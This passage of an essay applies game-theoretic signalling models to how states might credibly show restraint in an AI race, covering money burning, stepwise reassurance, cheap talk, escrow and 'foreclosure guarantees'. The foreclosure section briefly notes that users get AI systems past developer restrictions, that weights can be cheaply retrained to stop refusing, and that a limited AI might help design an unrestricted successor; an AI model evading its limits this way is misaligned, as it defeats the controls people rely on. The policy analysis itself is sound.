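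Ben-Porath and Dekel find the same gap in a game where two players get 90 each by matching on one action, 72 each by matching on another and nothing if they differ. They prove that a choice of many small payments closes it. Suppose that in the running example a state can pay any multiple of 0.5:

| Payment | Most the state could get by then racing | What it could count on instead |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 2, by racing without paying |
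| 2 | 2 | 2.5, by paying 2.5 and restraining |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3, by paying 2 and restraining |
| 1 | 3 | 3.5, by paying 1.5 and restraining |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4, by paying 1 and restraining |
| 0 | 4 | 4.5, by paying 0.5 and restraining |

Each row depends on the one above it. Once a payment of 2.5 shows that a state will restrain, it makes no sense to pay 2 and then race, so a payment of 2 shows the same thing. The same reasoning applies to each row down to the last, where paying nothing also shows that the state will restrain. Both states then restrain, and each gets 5. The steps between payments must be smaller than R − T, which is 1 here, so that paying one step more and restraining always beats racing.

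States that could choose among many speeds of development might need much finer steps, because the gap between the best result and the next best could be small. Ben-Porath and Dekel give an example with a continuous range of actions in which the elimination rules out no equilibria. They can restore the result only by treating that range as the limit of increasingly fine finite sets of actions.

### Why the payment might fail

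The table shows how much reasoning the argument requires. Shimoji found that extensive-form rationalizability, another standard of rational play, gives the same outcome in Ben-Porath and Dekel's games, so the result does not depend on one method of elimination. But a government relying on it must still trust its rival to follow the whole chain of reasoning, a difficulty reflected in the title of a later paper, *How burning money requires a lot of rationality to be effective*.

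Even a single payment is a gamble. A state that pays 2.5 and restrains gets 2.5 if its rival also restrains and −2.5 if its rival races. To prefer this to the 2 points from mutual racing, the state must be more than 90 percent sure that its rival will restrain after seeing the payment. For the smallest convincing payment, just above 2, it must be more than 80 percent sure. To restrain without paying, it need only be two-thirds sure. A state also would not pay if it thought its rival had an even chance of restraining anyway, because it could expect 3 points by racing without paying. Payment therefore makes sense only for a state that doubts its rival will restrain without it but is very confident that the payment will change that.

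The rival may also misread the payment. Rubinstein (1991) argues in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* that a good model should describe a situation as the people in it perceive it. Ben-Porath and Dekel report his observation that people do not see burning money as relevant to the game. A rival might attribute the payment to domestic politics or a mistake. This problem is worse in the version with many small payments, because a state that reasons correctly never pays in that version, so a payment gives the rival some evidence that the state does not reason correctly.

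Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that the payment is a deliberate signal of restraint. If the payment is a mistake, the rival keeps its earlier estimate of a 30 percent chance that the state will restrain. The rival's overall estimate of the chance of restraint is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, just below the two-thirds needed for it to hold back, so it races.

Usually both sides can make sacrifices, and this can make a sacrifice less informative. Ben-Porath and Dekel take a stag hunt with R = 9, T = 7, P = 6 and S = 0, in which a player can burn 1.5. If only one player had this option, both would restrain and nothing would be burned. When both have it and choose simultaneously whether to burn, the elimination removes only the plan of burning and then racing regardless of what the other did. Both players may burn 1.5 and then race, which leaves each with 4.5 instead of the 6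 they would get by racing without burning. This can happen if each expects mutual restraint only when it alone has burned. Burning no longer reveals what a player will do, because the player can still decide after seeing whether the other has burned too.

Making sacrifices in turn can restore the result, but Ben-Porath and Dekel's proof for several players requires that no player sees the sacrifices made after its own. Rival governments would keep watching each other. Signalling by turning down a safe alternative has the same weakness, but signalling hidden preferences does not, because a rival's sacrifice cannot change what the sender wants.

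### Costly policies with many observers

A costly act can also create uncertainty about which equilibrium players will reach. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) models a policy maker defending a status quo, such as a fixed exchange rate, against many small speculators. Each speculator has slightly inaccurate private information about the strength of the status quo. A status quo with strength 0.6 survives unless more than 60 percent of speculators attack. Suppose an attack costs each speculator 0.4 and earns 1 if the status quo falls. When the private errors are small, there is only one equilibrium, as in other global games. The status quo falls if its strength is below 0.6 and survives if it is above.

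The policy maker, who knows the strength, can now lower its own payoff to make attacking more expensive. In one equilibrium the speculators ignore such steps, so the policy maker never takes one and the threshold stays at 0.6. There are many other equilibria. If the speculators hold off when they see a step that lowers the policy maker's payoff by 0.2, the status quo survives at any strength above 0.2, but if they hold off only when the loss is 0.5, it survives only above 0.5.

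A very weak policy maker would lose more than it gained by adopting the policy, and a very strong one does not need it. Speculators who see the policy can therefore infer that the policy maker's strength is somewhere in between, where an attack fails if few of them join. Each speculator can then hold off because it expects the others to. Angeletos and colleagues say the policy maker is caught in a "policy trap", because the speculators' expectations determine both which policy is worth adopting and whether it works.

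They expect the same result even if the policy is pure money burning, with no effect on the speculators' payoffs. The result can also survive when each speculator sees the policy with a small private error. The equilibria pass a standard forward-induction test, so the kind of reasoning that selected the best outcome in Ben-Porath and Dekel's game does not select a single outcome here. The policy reveals something about the policy maker's strength to many observers who have to coordinate their response, whereas the payment in Ben-Porath and Dekel's game revealed a plan and only one observer had to respond.

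With one large speculator instead of many small ones, a single outcome would remain as the errors shrank, because that speculator would know it could end the status quo alone. Two rival states are closer to this case. The policy trap is a more likely problem for a government trying to hold together an AI agreement among many countries or companies, each of which would leave if enough others did. Making a large sacrifice to show support for the agreement could either reassure the members or convince them that it was in trouble.

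## How can a state show that it prefers restraint?

The sacrifices in Ben-Porath and Dekel's games work because the rival knows the state's preferences and is uncertain only about what it will do. Governments often don't know each other's preferences. Suppose instead that each state has one of two sets of preferences, called types, and only the state itself knows which. A trustworthy state has the usual payoffs of R = 5, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. A greedy state differs only in that its T is 6, so it races whatever it expects its rival to do.

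Let a state's trust, t, be the probability it gives to its rival being trustworthy. If trustworthy rivals restrain and greedy ones race, t is also the chance that the rival will restrain, so a trustworthy state restrains only if t is at least two-thirds. When t is 0.6 for both, two trustworthy states race and get a payoff of 2 each, although each would have restrained if it had known the other was trustworthy.

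Scholars of international relations disagree about whether a state can convince others that it prefers restraint. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes the dispute. Offensive realists hold that a state can almost never be confident of another's intentions and must prepare for the worst. Optimists reply that a trustworthy state can take steps that would require a greedy state to give up too much. Realists answer with the "Goldilocks problem", which is that even trustworthy states will not risk restraint when it is dangerous, and greedy states will fake it when it is safe.

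### Why spending money does not help

A costly signal is an action whose cost gives rivals reason to change their beliefs about the sender's type or intention. The clearest case is a separating equilibrium, in which the two types of sender act differently, so the action reveals the sender's type.

In this game, a state cannot show that it is trustworthy simply by destroying something valuable. Suppose that its rival will show restraint if it sees the state give up a certain number of points, and will race otherwise. Reassuring the rival moves a trustworthy state from mutual racing to mutual restraint, which raises its payoff from 2 to 5, so it would give up at most 3 points. A greedy state uses the rival's trust to race alone, which raises its payoff from 2 to 6, so it would give up as many as 4. A greedy state would therefore make any sacrifice that a trustworthy one would. Giving up 3.5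 points would even be evidence of greed, because only a greedy state could profit from it.

Giving up 2.5 signalled restraint in the last section, but it no longer does so once preferences are hidden, because a greedy state could give up 2.5, race alone and still end up with 3.5. For a signal to separate the two types, a greedy state must lose more by sending it than a trustworthy one does. Yoder and Haynes list some candidates from military policy, such as cutting forces, passing up an easy chance to expand, or investing in weapons that are useful mainly for defence. A state with no wish to attack loses little by doing any of these.

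### A first step that a greedy state would refuse

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000), a state signals that it prefers restraint by showing restraint on a smaller matter. The central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes describe a two-round version in which both states choose whether to race or show restraint, see what the other did, and then choose again.

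Suppose the first round carries a fraction a of the stakes and the second carries the rest, so mutual restraint is worth 5a in the first round and 5(1 − a) in the second. In the separating equilibrium, trustworthy states restrain in the first round and greedy states race. If both states restrain, each knows the other is trustworthy and both restrain again in the second round; otherwise, both race in the second round.

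If a greedy state is sure its rival is trustworthy, racing at once gets it 6a instead of 5a in the first round, a gain of a. If it restrains first, it keeps the rival's trust and can exploit the rival in the second round, when it gets 6(1 − a) instead of 2(1 − a), a gain of 4(1 − a). It therefore races at once if a is greater than 4(1 − a), that is, if the first round carries more than 80 percent of the stakes.

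A trustworthy state has different reasons to restrain. Against a trustworthy rival, it gains a in the first round, because it prefers 5 to 4, and 3(1 − a) in the second. Against a greedy rival, it loses 2a by restraining while the rival races. It restrains if

t[a + 3(1 − a)] ≥ (1 − t)2a,

which simplifies to t ≥ 2a/3. When the first round carries 85 percent of the stakes, the trust needed is about 0.567, compared with 0.667 when the states choose only once. Two trustworthy states with a trust of 0.6 would now restrain. Each expects 3.12 from doing so and 3.02 from racing at the start.

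The improvement is modest because so much is at stake in the first round. But a greedy state that is unsure of its rival needs less temptation to give itself away. It too would lose 2a by restraining against a racing rival, so it races first whenever a is greater than 4t/(2 + 3t). This allows a smaller first step when trust is lower:

| Trust | Smallest first step a greedy state refuses | Largest first step a trustworthy state risks |
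|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63% of the stakes | 90% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 30% |

When trust is 0.5, a trustworthy state would take a first step worth two-thirds of the stakes, but a greedy one would not. A step worth 80 percent would be too risky even for a trustworthy state. Greedy states would also take a step worth 20 percent if that restraint were enough to win the rival's trust. The surer a greedy rival is that the state facing it is trustworthy, the more it hopes to gain by waiting, so a state with a good reputation needs a larger first step to expose a greedy rival.

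In the bottom row, no step is both informative and acceptable. With these payoffs, that happens whenever trust is below two-ninths, or about 22 percent. Yoder and Haynes quote a stronger conclusion from Kydd's later book, that states which want only security can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at first. The conclusions differ because the payoffs differ. When trust is very low, the first step has to be tiny, so nearly all of each state's payoff depends on the second round, where being trusted is worth 4 to a greedy state and only 3 to a trustworthy one. With Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, it is worth the same to both types. If the greedy state here got 4 from mutual restraint and 5 from racing alone, there would be a first step that works at every level of trust.

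The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a policy along these lines in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A state would announce a small concession, carry it out without waiting for an agreement, invite the other side to respond, and make larger concessions if it did. Starting small limits the loss if the rival is greedy. In Kydd's model, however, the first concession should not be too small, because a greedy rival would match a trivial one for a chance at a bigger gain.

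Reassurance of this kind does not remove the bad equilibrium, because neither state gains by restraining alone if both expect racing in both rounds. Yoder and Haynes, like Kydd, set this equilibrium aside as unrealistic for states that trust each other enough. They argue that each state can use restraint in the first round to judge what the other wants and also as a cue for what to expect in the second. That is plausible, but it assumes that states will already coordinate on taking the first step. In their laboratory test of the model, medium-sized first steps built the most cooperation, though much less than predicted.

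The method also requires stakes that states can divide. Two governments can limit one class of weapon before another, but an AI race might have a single prize at the end, and there may be no first step worth only half of it.

### Costs that depend on later conduct

Kydd's first step is costly because the state gives up a chance to exploit its rival. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two other kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it spends something now that it cannot recover, whatever it does later. It ties its hands when it arranges to face a penalty later if, and only if, it breaks its word.

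Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that these two kinds differ in two respects at once: when the state pays, and whether the cost depends on what it does later. Separating the two questions gives four kinds of cost. Quek's own examples are mostly threats, but arms control offers examples of each:

| | Cost does not depend on later conduct | Cost depends on later conduct |
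|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost: demolishing a reactor's cooling tower, as North Korea did in 2008 | Reducible cost: building a plant to turn bomb uranium into reactor fuel, which pays for itself only if the state keeps dismantling warheads |
| **Paid later** | Instalment cost: paying each year to host inspectors | Tied hands: accepting that sanctions will return after a breach, as Iran did in its 2015 nuclear agreement |

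Real signals usually mix several kinds. Demolishing the tower, for example, also made the reactor slower to restart. A government can stop paying for inspections, and Quek notes that a promise of future instalments may need something to make it believable, such as a penalty for stopping.

The right-hand column is more useful to a state trying to prove that it is not greedy. A sunk cost or a fixed series of instalments does not reduce what a greedy state gains from deception, so it fails for the reason already given. A penalty for racing against a restrained rival does reduce that gain. If the penalty is 2, a greedy state's T falls from 6 to 4, and its payoffs become the same as a trustworthy state's. A greedy state might still accept the penalty, because mutual restraint gives it 5 instead of 2, so acceptance does not reveal its type. But the rival no longer needs to know the type, because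 both types now prefer restraint if they expect it in return.

A penalty of 0.5 would achieve neither aim. A greedy state would accept it, race against a restrained rival and still get a payoff of 5.5. The penalty must exceed 1 to change what a greedy state does, and the rival must believe that someone will impose it.

A reducible cost avoids part of that problem because the state pays in advance. Suppose a state deposits 2 points with a third party and gets them back only if it exercises restraint. A greedy state that raced alone would again end up with 4. But a trustworthy state would also lose its deposit if it raced in self-defence, reducing its payoff from mutual racing to 0. A state that doubts its rival may therefore refuse to pay the deposit, even though it could safely accept a penalty that applied only to racing alone.

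The evidence that people respond to these costs comes mainly from studies of threats. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both of Fearon's kinds of signal affected how the members judged a leader's resolve, or willingness to fight. Quek gave 1,707 American adults a story about a country that threatens war over territory, and varied the kind and size of the cost. All four kinds of cost made the threat more credible when they were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low.

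However, someone who buys ammunition to back a threat shows a willingness to fight, which is what a state trying to reassure its rival wants to disprove. These experiments support the idea that people notice costs, but they do not establish that a costly promise of restraint would persuade a suspicious government.

### Whether talk can reveal a type

Aumann's objection to promises also applies to claims about hidden preferences. With only the two types described so far, a greedy state has an incentive to repeat whatever a trustworthy state says. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that talk can still be informative when states' preferences differ by degree.

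In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. In the terms used here, acquiring them is racing:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 0 | −d |
| **State races** | μ − c | −c |

The cost of the weapons to the state is c, the harm from being unarmed against an armed rival is d, and the gain from being the only one armed is μ. Subtracting 5 from every payoff in the running example gives a state of this kind with c = 3, d = 5 and μ = 2.

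Each government knows its own cost c but not its rival's. This cost can include anything that makes weapons unattractive, such as a leader's other uses for the money. A state with c below μ is greedy, because it races even against a restrained rival. Every other state has stag-hunt payoffs.

Even a few greedy states can make everyone race. Let d = 10 and μ = 0.1, and let c be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 8. Only 1.25 percent of states are greedy. But a state that sees a 1.25 percent chance of facing a racing rival will race if its own c is below about 0.22, which raises the share of racing states to 2.8 percent. States with a c of up to 0.38 then have a reason to race, which raises the share again. By the fifteenth step, every state races, although nearly 99 percent would prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome.

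Baliga and Sjöström give the exact condition for this spiral. Let F(c) be the share of states whose cost is no higher than c. If F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, racing is the only equilibrium, however small μ is. The spiral can stop early if states with low costs are rare enough, or if governments know each other's costs fairly precisely. Kydd's model has no such spiral because it has only two types, so there are no intermediate states through which fear can spread from greedy states to the rest.

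When governments can communicate, the game has three stages. Each government learns its own cost of racing, both announce a message at the same time, and both then choose whether to race. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if states with low costs call themselves hawks and the rest call themselves doves, an arms race is certain.

In the arrangement that works, the "very tough" states, which have the lowest costs, and the "normal" states, which have high costs, both say that they are doves. Only the "fairly tough" states, whose costs are in between, say that they are hawks. If both states say hawk, both restrain. If one says hawk and the other says dove, both race. If both say dove, normal states restrain and very tough ones race.

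Very tough states say they are doves because they want to race against a rival that restrains, and most states that say they are doves will restrain. Normal states say the same because they want to avoid arms races and can tolerate an occasional betrayal. A fairly tough state cares more about matching its rival's choice, so it says it is a hawk, accepting more arms races to be certain that it will never restrain alone.

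With the numbers above, fairly tough states have a cost between about 1.20 and 1.72 and make up 6.6 percent of all states. Their incentive to say hawk is small. A state with a cost of 1.5 expects −1.40 if it says hawk, −1.42 if it says dove and races, and −1.59 if it says dove and restrains unless it faces a hawk.

Removing so few states is enough to stop the spiral because it leaves a gap in the range of costs among the states that say dove. After two dove messages, each government sees a 16 percent chance that its rival is very tough, which gives any state with a cost below about 1.68 a reason to race. But every state that says dove has a cost either below 1.20, in which case it was going to race anyway, or above 1.72, so no further states join in.

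Without talk, both states race every time. With it, the chances depend on how much a state gains by racing alone:

| Gain from racing alone (μ) | Greedy states | Neither races | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25% | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 0.125% | 85% | 11% | 4% |
| 0.001 | 0.0125% | 95% | 4% | 1% |

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of mutual restraint approaches certainty as μ approaches zero, but in this example it does so slowly. Even when only about one state in 800 is greedy, there is a 15 percent chance that at least one side races. If μ rises above about 0.6, this kind of equilibrium disappears. Halving all the numbers, so that d is 5 as in the running example, lowers that limit to 0.3, which is below the running example's μ of 2.

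The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that a state gains little by racing alone, which is a poor fit for an AI race in which the first to finish gains a great deal. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, the gain from racing alone corresponds to the value of a head start, which is the reason for racing.

A trustworthy government can also prove less by talking than it would like. In the first row of the table, hearing a rival say "dove" raises the probability that the rival is a normal state from 78 to 84 percent. Only "hawk" proves that a state prefers mutual restraint, because no greedy state would send that message. But a government could hardly rely on its rival to interpret a hostile speech that way unless both already understood the convention. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that there are always equilibria in which both sides ignore the messages, and that a second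 informative equilibrium produces restraint only about half the time when μ is small.

### Doubts about the technology instead of the rival

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion by changing what the governments are unsure about. In their model, each government is sure of the other's character but unsure whether current military technology favours attack. If it does, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it favours defence, they are in a stag hunt. Each government has its own slightly inaccurate evidence about which game they are in.

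The running example fits Acharya and Ramsay's model exactly if T is 6 for both states when the technology favours attack and 4 when it favours defence. A government whose evidence points clearly to attack will race. One whose evidence points to attack slightly less clearly fears that its rival has the clearer evidence, so it races too. Racing also spreads this way in the global games described earlier, but there it stops once the danger is great enough to make restraint attractive. In their model it never stops, because a state in the stag hunt must be at least two-thirds confident that its rival will show restraint, however strong its own evidence that the technology favours defence.

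With each further layer of reasoning about its rival's reasoning, a government needs evidence that is stronger by a third of the largest possible error. The layers never end, so no evidence is strong enough. Acharya and Ramsay treat these chains of reasoning as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their rivals see them, and do not suppose that leaders actually reason this way.

If the governments can talk, but only one may speak and it has a finite list of messages, both still race in every equilibrium. Suppose some message persuaded the rival to restrain. A speaker whose evidence was slightly too weak for it to restrain would send the same message, because racing gets it 4 if the rival restrains and only 2 if the rival races. A listener whose own evidence was only just good enough for it to restrain could then no longer be two-thirds confident that the speaker would restrain, so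 it would race. Once that listener raced, others with slightly better evidence would lose confidence too.

Acharya and Ramsay prove that talk still fails when both governments may speak and each has two messages, but only if R − T is less than one-seventh of P − S. That limit is about 0.29 in the running example, where R − T is 1, so the proof does not cover it. They do not know how far beyond the limit the result extends. They also give an example in which one-way talk does produce restraint, with R = 12, T = 7, P = 8 and S = 0. Aumann's objection does not apply there because T is smaller than P, so a state that plans to race has no reason to persuade its rival to hold back.

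The two models reach different conclusions about talk because the governments in them are uncertain about different things. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a government's cost gives it no information about its rival's. Governments with different costs hold the same belief about the rival but weigh the risks differently, so some prefer a message that others would avoid. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, both governments are trying to learn the same fact. A government with worse evidence also expects its rival to have worse evidence, and every government that means to race wants to send whichever message is most reassuring. No middle group has a reason to identify itself, so there is no gap to stop the fear from spreading.

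Acharya and Ramsay compare their model to the period before the First World War, when governments were unsure how much an attacker would gain by moving first. They think it does not fit the Second World War, when the problem was what Germany wanted. Whether a misjudgement is shared may also matter over time. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, find that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict.

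An AI race involves both kinds of doubt. A government may be unsure whether a rival's leaders would exploit a lead, which depends on their preferences, and a well-chosen first step by the rival could help to resolve that doubt. Both governments may also be unsure whether a lead would be worth exploiting given the shared danger, which depends partly on the technology. Promises of good intentions don't address this second doubt, and shared evidence about the danger would do more to help the governments learn which game they are in. Acharya and Ramsay's result is also less bleak if the evidence can show how great the danger is, because a large enough danger would stop racing from spreading.

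## Why is restraint harder to signal when the prize is decisive power?

In the last section, any penalty above 1 was enough to stop a greedy state with T = 6 from exploiting a restrained rival. Some writers on AI expect a far bigger prize, because they think the first state to build AI much more capable than people could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. If this prospect raises a greedy state's T from 6 to 50, the penalty must exceed 45.

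In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether a state could reassure its rivals in this situation. They write about the United States, which they think has some chance of acquiring powerful AI well before any other country.

### A promise about use

In the games so far, a state shows restraint by holding back development. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean that a state may build powerful AI but promises not to "trample" other countries, that is, not to use the AI to threaten their survival. They want to prevent a rival from starting a war because it expects to be trampled. They leave aside policies that would stop any state from gaining a decisive advantage, such as keeping AI capabilities balanced between countries or not building superintelligence.

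A promise not to trample could still affect the race. If the prospect of being trampled lowers S from 0 to −7, a trustworthy state needs to be 90 percent confident of its rival's restraint. If the state fully believed the promise, S would return to 0. If it thought the promise had an even chance of holding, S would be −3.5 and the required confidence about 85 percent. A binding promise would also lower T for the state that made it, because the power to trample raised T to 50.

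Patell and Guest's model has three stages:

1. Chance makes the leading state either trustworthy or greedy. Only that state learns which, though its rival knows the odds. The leading state then sends a signal of size m.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side c and ends the game.
3. If the rival has not attacked, the leading state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to trample. If it does not, both sides get 0. If it does, the rival loses V_B, which is more than c. A greedy state gains V_D by trampling, and a trustworthy one gains nothing.

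In the running example, the greedy state's gain, V_D, corresponds to T − R, which is 45 when T is 50. The cost of war, c, can be set at 3, the difference between the payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing.

Two problems make signalling harder here than in an ordinary crisis. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. The state sends its signal while other countries can still resist it, but its rival wants to know how the state will act once they can't. Good conduct under today's limits is weak evidence about that. A sum that seems large now may also seem trivial once AI has multiplied the country's economy.

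The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. Standard signalling models assume fixed preferences, but elections and coups replace leaders, and leaders change their minds. A rival may suspect that American aims would become more aggressive as the United States approached dominance. No official has ever held that much power, so no one's past behavior could settle whether the suspicion is correct.

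### Four signals and what they cost a greedy state

Patell and Guest test the four kinds of costly signal that Quek distinguished. The table gives a greedy state's payoff after sending a signal of size m:

| Signal | Rival attacks | State tramples | State does not trample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −c | V_D − m | 0 |
| Sunk cost | −c − m | V_D − m | −m |
| Instalment cost | −c | V_D − m | −m |
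| Reducible cost | −c − m | V_D − m | 0 |

A state that signals restraint with tied hands or a reducible cost loses m if it tramples its rival and nothing if it keeps its word. A greedy state therefore keeps its word when m is at least V_D, and a rival that knows this has no reason to attack.

With a sunk or instalment cost, the state loses m either way. Such spending fails, as before, because a greedy state gains more from being trusted than a trustworthy one does. A trustworthy state would spend at most c to prevent a war, while a greedy one would spend up to c + V_D. With the numbers above, m would have to exceed 48 to deter greedy states, but trustworthy states would spend no more than 3. Spending may still help indirectly, if voters resent a broken promise more when it has already cost them a lot.

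The simplest way for a government to commit to restraint is to promise publicly that it will respect other countries' sovereignty however powerful its AI becomes. Voters and foreign governments could then punish it for breaking its word, but Patell and Guest doubt that the punishment would be large enough. American voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, particularly if their own country seems to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with decisive power might no longer need anything from them. A country that ruled by force would still lose the chance to lead by example.

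### Assets in escrow

A reducible cost does not depend on anyone's anger. Patell and Guest's main example is escrow, a deposit held by a third party, as in the last section. The deposit must be worth at least V_D, and they see three difficulties.

The first question is when to return the deposit. If the third party returns everything on a fixed date, a greedy state can wait until then and trample. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the state can keep using, such as a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control. The state could run its AI on them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Losing the chips would also leave the state with less computing power for the attack itself, so this deposit might hold its value better than money. Another option is to return the deposit a set time after the state reaches an agreed level of AI, which would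 give rivals a period of relative safety to negotiate or catch up.

The second difficulty is how large the deposit should be. A deposit that matches the gain from world dominance may be politically impossible, and one that voters would accept may soon look small. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts.

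The third problem is theft. A state strong enough to overpower its rivals might also be strong enough to take its assets back from the third party holding them. The third party could threaten to destroy the assets at the first sign of an attack, so the state would have to strike its rivals and the third party at once to recover them.

Another drawback is that, under the model's payoffs, a state also loses its deposit if its rival attacks it. A trustworthy state that expects certain war if it deposits nothing will risk a deposit of 1 as long as the chance of war despite the deposit is below 75 percent, but it will risk a deposit of 45 only if that chance is below about 6 percent. An agreement could return the deposit to a state that had been attacked, but the two sides might disagree about who started the war.

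### Who would accept a binding promise

As in the last section, both types accept a penalty or deposit large enough to bind them. Here they accept it because the rival is certain to attack a state that refuses.

The result changes if the rival might not carry out its attack. If it attacks only half the time after a refusal, a greedy state has an even chance of gaining 45 or losing 3 by refusing. That averages to a gain of 21, so it refuses. A trustworthy state has nothing to gain by refusing, so it accepts. Acceptance would then be good evidence of a state's intentions, but the greedy states would still be free to trample. Greedy states would accept a binding promise only if they thought an attack was at least 94 percent likely.

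*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a leading state has no incentive to sign a treaty that benefits only the trailing state. This is true of a greedy leader that does not expect an attack, but a trustworthy leader has a reason to sign if the treaty has even a small chance of preventing a war.

### When leaders change

Patell and Guest model the type shift problem by supposing that a trustworthy state turns greedy with probability p before it gains its advantage. Its rival loses pV_B on average if it waits and c if it attacks, so it waits only if p is no greater than c/V_B. If the rival would lose 3 from war and 30 from being trampled, it will tolerate at most a 10 percent chance that the state turns greedy. Three changes of government, each with a 5 percent chance of bringing in leaders who would trample the rival, create a combined chance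 of about 14 percent, which is above that limit.

Patell and Guest present this as a reason why even tied hands may fail. But their calculation assumes that a state that turns greedy will trample. A penalty as large as V_D would deter that state just as it deters one that was greedy from the start. The promise fails only if the new leaders want dominance more than the penalty allows for, or the penalty has lost its force. Evidence of good character is more fragile because it concerns only the leaders who provided it.

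Patell and Guest think the United States could start now on some measures that would make it harder for a new leader to act alone. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against another state. It could also close the exceptions that let a president indefinitely keep a covert operation from most members of the intelligence committees. The Defense Department could stop using its most secretive reporting rules for weapons developed with AI. Each step makes trampling a little more politically damaging, and they hope that several together might be enough. They also see a risk that new rules for AI-derived weapons would convince rivals that such weapons were on the way.

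### Taking the option away

A state could make trampling impossible rather than try to set a large enough penalty for it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The state might build AI systems that lack the necessary abilities, such as designing new superweapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks, or systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them against another country, even on the government's orders.

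Developers cannot currently guarantee that an AI system lacks dangerous abilities or that it will refuse to use them. Dangerous abilities tend to come with general ones, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. Users still regularly get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent. Even a system that only helped with ordinary science might produce discoveries that people could turn into weapons without its help. Ruling that out could mean giving up much of the technology's benefit.

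Even if a guarantee worked, a rival would need to verify that the AI systems it knows about have the promised limits and that no secret systems exist. The first is hard to verify because developers want to keep their methods secret, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. The second would probably require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country.

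Successor systems cause a further problem, because AI already helps to build new AI. A system that refuses to help its government trample a rival might still help to design a successor that would agree. In principle, each generation could refuse to work on any successor without the same guarantee, but the guarantee would then have to survive every step. If it had a 99 percent chance of surviving each one, the chance of failure within ten generations would be almost 10 percent, which is the most the rival in the last example would tolerate.

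Patell and Guest are wary of this solution for another reason. Engineers may need to change an AI system's goals if the system turns out to be dangerous, and a guarantee that nobody can remove would prevent this. The method could also lock in bad principles as firmly as good ones.

Special hardware might offer a more limited guarantee. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie consider mechanisms on AI chips that would enforce agreed limits. Some guarantees would preserve the existing balance of power. Others would let the balance shift but protect each state's sovereignty, in particular by leaving its nuclear deterrent intact. The second kind is closer to what Patell and Guest have in mind. The technology may take several years to develop.

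Limits on weapons are another possible way to signal restraint. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attack. Rivals would feel safe only if such weapons made up most of the arsenal and nobody could fool their sensors. The owner might fake an attack to unlock the weapons, or an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A missile that switches itself off inside certain borders would be harder to fool, because it has to detect only its own location.

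Another proposal is a mechanism that automatically disables some of a state's own key assets, such as the power supply to its military data centres, if it strikes first. The closest precedent is the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, under which a complaint would bring back sanctions unless the United Nations Security Council voted to prevent it. The danger is a false alarm, since an enemy that could fake the trigger could disarm the state without firing a shot. Patell and Guest describe all these mechanisms as speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

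### How much reassurance a doubtful rival needs

The model assumes that the leading state is certain to gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest are hopeful because they think a real rival would doubt this. The rival might not be sure that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would get it, or that the United States would use it to trample anyone. It might also expect the advantage to be temporary, so the promise of restraint would have to hold only until the rival caught up.

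The condition for preventive war lets us quantify this. Suppose again that the rival attacks if it sees more than a 10 percent chance of being trampled. If it is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it must be at least 90 percent confident that the United States would show restraint. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then be the one to get it, it needs only 67 percent confidence, which a modest signal might provide.

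Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reject relying on trust in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, writing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". They point out that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. They expect powerful states to threaten to sabotage any AI project that seems to threaten their survival, and they want to turn those threats into a stable deterrent through clear warnings, agreed limits and verification.

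Patell and Guest object that this dismisses trust without considering how a state might deliberately build it. Hendrycks and Khoja's example covers only assurances, and Patell and Guest agree that private assurances are cheap talk. The two sides disagree about promises backed by penalties, deposits or technical limits. If a decisive advantage is certain and very valuable, Patell and Guest's own condition supports the pessimists, because m would have to be very large.

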